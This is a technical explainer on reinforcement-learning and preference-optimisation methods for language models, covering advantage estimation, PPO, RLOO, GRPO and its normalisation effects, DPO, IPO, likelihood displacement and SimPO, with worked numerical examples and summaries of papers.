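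$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves $r - V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own change counts. Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.25, 0.30 and 0.80 before the three tokens:

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
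| First | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the second token gets most of the credit because it raised the expected reward most. With $\lambda = 1$, the first token also gets credit for everything that happened after it, including luck, so its advantage is noisier. But the gradient at $\lambda = 1$ is unbiased even when the critic is poor, while a smaller $\lambda$ introduces bias whenever the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and Moritz's paper treats bias as the more serious problem, because collecting more data does not remove it.

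Choosing $\lambda$ is harder for long responses. In a 1,000-token response with $\lambda = 0.95$, the actual reward has a weight of less than $10^{-22}$ in the first token's advantage, which therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, avoid this by setting $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$ for a response of length $H$. The reward's weight at the first token then stays near $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 14% at $\alpha = 0.5$, whatever the length.

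The critic is often as large as the policy and needs its own optimiser state during training. *What Broke & Why* estimates that removing the critic frees close to half of a run's memory.

### The case for RLOO over PPO

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that RLHF does not need a critic. PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. PPO's methods for reducing gradient noise were designed for agents that start from random weights. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients should be less noisy, and reducing the noise further is not worth the added bias. The reward also arrives only when the response is complete, so it is natural to treat the whole response as a single action.

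They tested the first part of this argument by training Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0. Across their datasets and models, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. RLOO also beat PPO, DPO and RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best-scoring response. The experiments used chat and summarisation tasks with learned reward models, so they provide little evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

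### Three ways to compare a group

Suppose a model writes $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The group-based advantages are

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{centred}} = r_i - \bar r, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The centred version belongs to Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025.

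In a group of eight responses with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The RLOO baseline for a correct response is 1/7, because one of the other seven is correct. For a wrong response, the baseline is 2/7.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO (centred) | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

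Some code calculates the standard deviation with $G - 1$ in the denominator, which would change GRPO's values to +1.62 and −0.54.

RLOO's baseline never includes the response's own reward, so it satisfies the condition for an unbiased gradient. The group mean does include it, but the only effect is to shrink every advantage by the same factor. If $b_i$ is the RLOO baseline, the rewards add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so

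$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

With eight responses the factor is 7/8, which turns 0.86 into 0.75. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for it exactly, so RLOO and the centred advantage are interchangeable. No single learning rate can compensate for the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ varies from group to group.

### Variance and credit assignment

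Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why a group average works well as a baseline. They rewrite the RLOO gradient as an average over all pairs of responses. With $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

An average of this form is a U-statistic, a type of estimator that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. The standard theory shows that the estimate is unbiased and that its mean squared error exceeds that of an ideal estimator, which uses the policy's true average reward on the prompt, by a term that shrinks as $1/G^2$. In a test on 500 arithmetic questions with 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, the error was close to the ideal estimator's with eight responses and almost indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64.

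This ideal estimator uses only one baseline per prompt. A critic can improve on this by estimating a separate baseline for each token. With a group baseline, every token in a correct response receives the same advantage, including tokens in a mistaken step that the model later corrected. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that the average reward of eight responses poorly approximated the value of partial responses.

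A learned critic can also be worse than a group average. *EVPO* (2026) found that explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic predicts, indicates whether the critic is worth using. A negative value means the critic's predictions add more noise than they remove.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 runs and found that the better method depends on the batch size. They describe each gradient estimate by its alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient, and its noise scale $\nu$. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

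$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

PPO's critic reduces noise but adds bias, so suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, while a group method has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 1,000 responses, the cosines are 0.65 for PPO and 0.45 for the group method. With 10,000 responses, they are 0.78 and 0.85. A larger batch reduces noise but not bias, so the group method has the higher cosine once the batch is large enough.

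The training results mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. On terminal tasks, where a 4-billion-parameter model ran commands over up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512. The methods tied at 2,048, where GRPO used 18–29% less compute. In one comparison, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

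Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the tests used for grading, and ran each terminal configuration only once. Their results still limit the scope of Ahmadian and colleagues' argument. A critic seems most useful when the batch is small and responses are long and take a lot of compute to generate.

### The size of GRPO's update

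When rewards are either 0 or 1, GRPO's update has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, then $\bar r = k/G$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average of $s_i$ over the correct and the wrong responses. Correct responses have an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and wrong ones have $-k/(G\sigma)$, so the average update is

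$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_+ \;-\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_-$$

Because $\sigma^2 = k(G-k)/G^2$, both coefficients are equal to $\sigma$. GRPO therefore moves the policy from wrong responses towards correct ones, by $\sigma$ times the gap between their average gradients. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, the multipliers are:

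| Correct responses | GRPO, σ | Dr. GRPO, σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Bay and Yearick's description of $\sigma$ as the size of the learning signal is true only for a fixed gap, and the gap can also differ between prompts. The identity holds for the first update on a batch, before clipping has any effect, and leaves out the KL penalty and length normalisation.

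### Easy and hard prompts

Dividing by $\sigma$ changes the objective because it gives prompts different weights. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the expected values of $s$ for correct and wrong responses. Since $s$ averages zero over all responses, $p\,m_+ + (1-p)\,m_- = 0$. The gradient of the success rate is $\nabla p = p\,m_+$, and combining the two equations gives

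$$\nabla p = p(1-p)(m_+ - m_-)$$

In a large group, $\sigma^2$ approaches $p(1-p)$, so Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of $p$. GRPO's multiplier approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which makes its update

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(m_+ - m_-) = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate. Both reach their maximum when the policy solves every prompt, but they weight improvements differently. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 56% adds more to the average success rate than raising it on another from 1% to 6%. In the arcsine objective, the first improvement adds 0.12 to its prompt's term and the second adds 0.29.

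| Success rate | Weight GRPO puts on a small gain in $p$ | GRPO's multiplier | Dr. GRPO's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The effect is symmetric, so GRPO puts extra weight both on prompts the model almost always solves and on those it almost never solves. Prompts of medium difficulty still produce the largest updates when the gap is the same, but by a smaller margin than under Dr. GRPO.

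Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, using solve rates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Assuming large groups and equal gaps, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it.

Small groups weaken the effect. In a group of two with one correct response, $\sigma$ is always 0.5, so dividing by it only doubles the learning rate and GRPO still maximises $p$. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that the share from very easy and very hard prompts rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

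In the same simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. This is weak evidence that dividing by $\sigma$ helps real models with hard problems, because each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one could not interfere with learning another. Since $\sigma$ is never more than 0.5, dividing by it also makes GRPO's updates at least twice as large at the same learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

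### Graded rewards

With graded rewards, the division also removes information about how much the responses differ. Two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 receive advantages of −1 and +1, the same as responses with rewards of 0 and 1. *SAPD* (2026) omits the division for this reason, although it concedes that a small spread in rewards does not prove the differences are meaningless.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to using the group mean as the baseline. If four wrong answers receive rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75, so the last answer gets an advantage of 0.75 even though it is wrong. CoRPO prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below a threshold for correctness. With a threshold of 0, all four advantages are negative.

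Garg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge solutions to coding or mathematics problems and report that CoRPO transferred better than GRPO from either subject to the other. However, reinforcing the least bad answer still raises the expected reward. If every group's mean were below the threshold, CoRPO would use a constant baseline, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. CoRPO's benefit must therefore come from the noise in individual updates or from groups whose mean is sometimes above the threshold.

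### Groups with no contrast

If all responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. For a prompt with success rate $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At $p = 0.05$, the probability that a group provides no contrast is 66% for a group of eight and 4% for a group of 64. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would provide no contrast, as would 17% of groups of 64.

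Hou (2026) gives an extreme example in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, where a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model solved 0.08% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems when the prompt contained only instructions. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight responses would have no correct response, and a run of 6,400 groups would yield only about 40 with both correct and incorrect responses. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3% and the share of these useful groups to 80%.

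DAPO discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups constant, but generating the discarded responses still uses compute. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, filtering required 3.5 times as many samples. Filtering also needs more samples as the model improves, because more groups become entirely correct.

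Adding artificial zero-reward samples to an all-correct group takes less compute as a way to give it non-zero advantages, but it does not add useful contrast. All the real responses receive the same advantage, so the update cannot favour one over another. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that adding one such sample to a group of eight gives each real response an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each 0.97. The paper reports that the larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

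### Whether group advantages are biased

Zhou and colleagues prove that the group gradient is unbiased if it omits the division by $\sigma$. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the advantage estimate is biased even without this division, but they consider only groups that contain both correct and wrong responses, so the two results are compatible.

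For a prompt with a 5% success rate and groups of eight responses, about 66% of groups contain no correct response, so their mean is 0, which is 5 percentage points too low. The other 34% are mixed, and their mean averages 14.9%, which is 9.9 points too high. These errors cancel over all groups, but within the mixed groups the baseline is too high, so the average advantage is too low. For easy prompts, the error in mixed groups has the opposite sign.

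This does not make the policy gradient point in the wrong direction. Groups with no contrast contribute nothing to the gradient, so leaving them out only rescales its average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g]}{P(\text{mixed})}$$

The same is true of a batch filtered by DAPO's method. When new prompts replace the discarded groups, the expected gradient has the same direction as without filtering. Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed would instead give hard prompts more weight, about three times as much at a 5% success rate.

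Yang and colleagues also show that correct answers to hard prompts receive too small an advantage within mixed groups. In this example, the average estimated advantage is 0.83, while the true advantage is 0.95. Almost all of the shortfall arises because centring gives 7/8 of the RLOO advantage, for every prompt.

Yang and colleagues therefore establish an error in individual advantage estimates, but not a bias in the direction of the overall gradient. They acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased when all groups are counted. Their correction gives more weight to hard prompts, and it improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Those gains are better evidence that emphasising hard prompts can help than that the original gradient was biased.

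### Group size

A larger group gives a better baseline and more often contains some contrast, but with a fixed number of responses it leaves room for fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues show that the error of the gradient for $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each depends on

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ the noise that would remain with an ideal baseline, and $c_3$ the extra noise from estimating the baseline. If the total $N = BG$ is fixed, the expression becomes $(c_1 G + c_2 + c_3/G)/N$, which is smallest at $G = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. The best group size should therefore depend on the model and the data but not on the compute budget.

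Their experiments give this only limited support. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a group size of 32 was best at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems, the best size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest. Each MATH setting had only one run, and all 18 scores fell between 74.9% and 78.2%.

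When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, group size also affects the objective. Bay and Yearick calculate that the expected update reaches 95% of its large-group value with 11 responses for a prompt with a 50% success rate, and with 69 for one with a 5% success rate. These figures are useful only to a developer who wants the arcsine weighting. Without the division, the expected update is $(G-1)/G$ of the true gradient at every success rate.

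### Length normalisation

GRPO usually averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. The formula in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each response's sum over tokens by $1/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the response's length.

In the example with two correct responses out of eight, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token gets a weight of −0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so tokens in long wrong answers receive a weaker penalty. Tokens in correct answers receive more reinforcement when the answer is short. The net effect on length therefore depends on how often the model is right. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the normalisation biases models towards longer outputs.

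Dr. GRPO removes both this factor and the division by $\sigma$. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so dividing by the same constant for every response keeps the update proportional to the true gradient, while dividing by each response's own length does not.

### Does normalisation matter in practice?

The effect may be small in ordinary mathematics training. In October 2026, Hou tested four variants of GRPO on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with groups of eight, 80 training steps and two random seeds. The variants' average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% with its two seeds, against 52.6% for the one standard run used as a reference. That lead is no larger than the difference between seeds of the same variant.

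The Dr. GRPO run also differs from the standard run in both length normalisation and division by $\sigma$, so the small difference Hou found cannot be attributed to either change alone. Responses in the main run averaged only 106 to 136 tokens, which left little room for a length bias to develop. The experiment rules out a large effect in short runs at this scale, but not one that emerges over thousands of steps.

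The division clearly worsens calibration when a model has to predict the probability of a random event. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to estimate whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the log of the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome, which is highest on average when the predicted probability matches the true one. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.29 for GRPO and 0.04 or less for GRPO without the division, PPO and RLOO. Accuracy was between 67% and 68% for all four, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

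A small example shows how the overconfidence arises. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of a group's responses predict 80% while the other half predict 90%. The 90% predictions score 0.12 higher if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it does not. On average they score lower, since $0.8 \times 0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.69 \approx -0.04$, so the policy should learn to predict 80%.

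However, all responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the division rescales their differences separately for each outcome. The 90% predictions get an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not, for an average of $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. GRPO therefore reinforces the overconfident prediction. In a simulation with known probabilities, this continued until the model predicted the lowest or highest value available, 1% or 99%.

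*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. If outcome $k$ has true probability $q_k$ and the rewards in groups with that outcome have standard deviation $\sigma_k$, GRPO with large groups updates the policy as though the probability were proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$. In the two-outcome example, this turns the 80% target into 96%. With more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the predictions or shift probability between outcomes.

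Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model trained to search the news and forecast events. Dividing by $\sigma$ made the probabilities progressively worse under two scoring rules but did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right. The predictions again became too extreme. They therefore train their forecaster with the centred advantage.

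## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

DPO trains on stored preference pairs, unlike PPO, RLOO and GRPO. Its loss requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses in a pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss by writing the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for that reward.

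### Deriving the loss

The KL-penalised objective has the optimum $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ exactly is infeasible, but it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

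$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log z^*(y_w) - \beta \log z^*(y_l)\big), \qquad z^*(y) = \pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and applying the usual reward-model loss gives DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \log z(y_w) - \log z(y_l), \qquad z(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

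The margin $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At the $\beta = 1$ optimum, their implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the true rewards minus $\beta \log Z$.

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

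$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is 0.5 at the start of training. It rises to 0.88 if the policy moves the wrong way and $\beta h$ falls to -2, and it drops to 0.12 once $\beta h$ reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

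### Testing the premises

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy can represent the optimum, and that the data cover the relevant responses. Under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF reach the same policy, although *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that they do so by different paths and at different speeds.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent circular preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time, no set of rewards produces this pattern. Even then, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, provided RLHF uses the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model for the same data. Circular preferences are therefore a problem for both methods and don't favour either.

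The fit also depends on how often each response appears in the dataset. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution, the best fit ranks responses by their average win rate against that distribution. When A, B and C are equally common in the circular example, each has a win rate of 50%, and DPO leaves the policy unchanged. When 80% of the responses are B and 10% each are A and C, the win rates are 71% for A, 50% for B and 29% for C, so DPO favours A.

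The assumption about the policy is false for real models, because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, illustrate what can go wrong with an example of three responses, D, E and F, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Their policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely.

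Suppose nearly all the pairs compare D with F. People prefer D, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of E, the best response. At $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ ends near 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ and raise the average to about 2.02. The data are unlimited and include every pair, so DPO's error comes only from how often each pair appears. If all pairs were equally common, DPO would also lower $\theta$.

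Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the fitted rewards are not limited to those the policy can express. AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. However, the example's one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and their analysis assumes a large $\beta$. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how much it harms a real language model.

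### Where the constraint goes

The assumption about coverage matters most for the reference constraint. The KL penalty in RLHF covers the policy's whole distribution, so a policy that drifts towards a new kind of response will sample it and be penalised. In DPO, $\beta$ only scales the margin on the training pairs.

Suppose the data for the A, B and C example compare only A and B, at $\beta = 1$. The loss then fixes the ratio of B to A and leaves C free:

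| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Optimum of the KL-penalised objective | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.582 | 0.30 |
| A policy that nearly always gives C | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.582 | 2.25 |

DPO's loss is the same for the last two policies. If C were a terrible answer, the loss would not prevent the policy from giving it 99% of the time. In practice, the policy usually stays closer to the reference because the optimiser starts there and takes a limited number of small steps, rather than because of $\beta$.

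On the pairs themselves, $\beta$ does set a target for $h$ as long as annotators disagree. If 80% of them prefer one response, the loss is lowest at $h = \ln 4/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of the preferred response should become 4 times higher relative to the reference, and at $\beta = 0.1$ about a million times higher. With two 200-token responses, the million-fold increase requires an average change of only 0.035 in each token's log-probability.

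When annotators always agree, the margin $h$ has no finite target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, so $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$ keeps falling as $h$ grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.31 at a margin of 10, 0.007 at 50 and 0.00005 at 100. A larger $\beta$ makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin, but the minimum is still at infinity. Azar and colleagues point out that annotators can easily all agree by chance. If the true preference is 80%, five annotators will all choose the better response about a third of the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous.

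RLHF faces the same infinite target in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that it is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and allows the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise attributes DPO's tendency towards near-certain answers to the lack of a reward model.

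In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a further limit for a family of losses that includes DPO. Under mild assumptions, if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already ideal. The margin is zero whenever the policy equals the reference, and for almost any preference data, some nonzero margin gives a lower loss. But RLHF has much the same property, because its optimum also reweights the reference on every prompt where rewards differ. The theorem is therefore a better argument against applying one $\beta$ to all prompts than against skipping the reward model.

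### IPO's fixed target

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward in the KL-penalised objective with a response's average win rate, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

On a pair with a unanimous preference, the loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$, and overshooting costs as much as falling short. The value follows from the win rates. If two responses are equally common in the data and people always prefer the first, it wins 75% of its comparisons (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and the other wins 25%. The difference is 1/2, and dividing by $\beta$ gives the target. For this pair, starting from a reference that gives each response 50%, the optimal probabilities of the preferred response are:

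| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses with a consistent order of preference. The policies trained with DPO ended up giving only the top response, whatever the value of $\beta$, while those trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when $\beta$ was larger. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

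IPO does not assume Bradley–Terry, but it can still rank responses as DPO does. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), IPO's optimum reweights the reference based on each response's win rate against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. With a fully flexible policy, DPO ranks responses by the same win rate, so both methods favour the same response most but move the policy different distances from the reference. Azar and colleagues do report a four-response example in which DPO picked a response that usually lost to two of the others, while IPO picked one that beat all three. If every pair was equally common, DPO's pick cannot be the optimum of its loss, because IPO's pick also has the highest average win rate.

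IPO also does not fix DPO's coverage problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls the ratio between two responses without keeping the probability of either one near the reference. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still adopts IPO for its bounded target, because an unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term.

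### Likelihood displacement

Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred response goes from 0.30 to 0.10 and the rejected one from 0.30 to 0.001. The preferred response is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, but the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.40 to 0.899. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign when the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

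They produced the effect by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to the same word with different spacing or capitals.

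The explanation lies in the model's last layer, which scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's own vector with the hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. DPO's gradient moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour a token other than these two.

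Suppose "No" has the vector (−2, 1), "Never" has (−3, −1) and "Yes" has (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2). Adding half of this difference to the hidden state leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2.5 and raises "Yes" by 2. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end at 0.53, 0.003 and 0.46. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, but the model now outputs "Yes" nearly half the time.

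For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 preference pairs with different scores, the preferred responses gained probability at low scores and lost more probability as scores rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict this loss.

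In safety training, displacement made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had models generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals and therefore very similar. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

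Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but larger shares brought the problem back, so this remedy requires discarding most of the data. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO. They note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests displacement is frequently harmless for such tasks.

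Later work supports the link between similarity and displacement and adds other causes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes displacement to "semantic spillover", in which an update to one response also changes the probability of related ones. Gopalan and colleagues show that the preferred response can lose probability even at the exact minimum of the loss, so better optimisation would not always prevent displacement.

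Displacement also occurs in models that handle images. *ACPO* (2026) reports that under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first, then dropped markedly after step 1,000. Its own asymmetric loss kept that reward steady by acting mainly on the rejected response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) seeks to prevent displacement by replacing the KL penalty. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead tries small changes to the weights and favours those that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Displacement is well established, but it has no standard remedy.

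### SimPO and KTO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), from *SimPO* (2024), targets a mismatch between DPO's reward and the way a model generates text. Suppose training raises a preferred response from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers a rejected one from 0.10 to 0.05. DPO's margin is about 3, which is in the right direction, but the model is still five times more likely to write the rejected response. SimPO drops the reference and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

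$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad m(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by length matters because a long response almost always has a lower total probability than a short one. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the log-probability is −2.2 for ten tokens and −22 for a hundred, but the average per token is −0.22 in both cases. The constant $\gamma$ requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a set amount. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the agreement between reward and generation as SimPO's main advantage and notes that DPO often lacks it. The agreement is only partial for responses of different lengths, since a model samples according to total probability and not the average.

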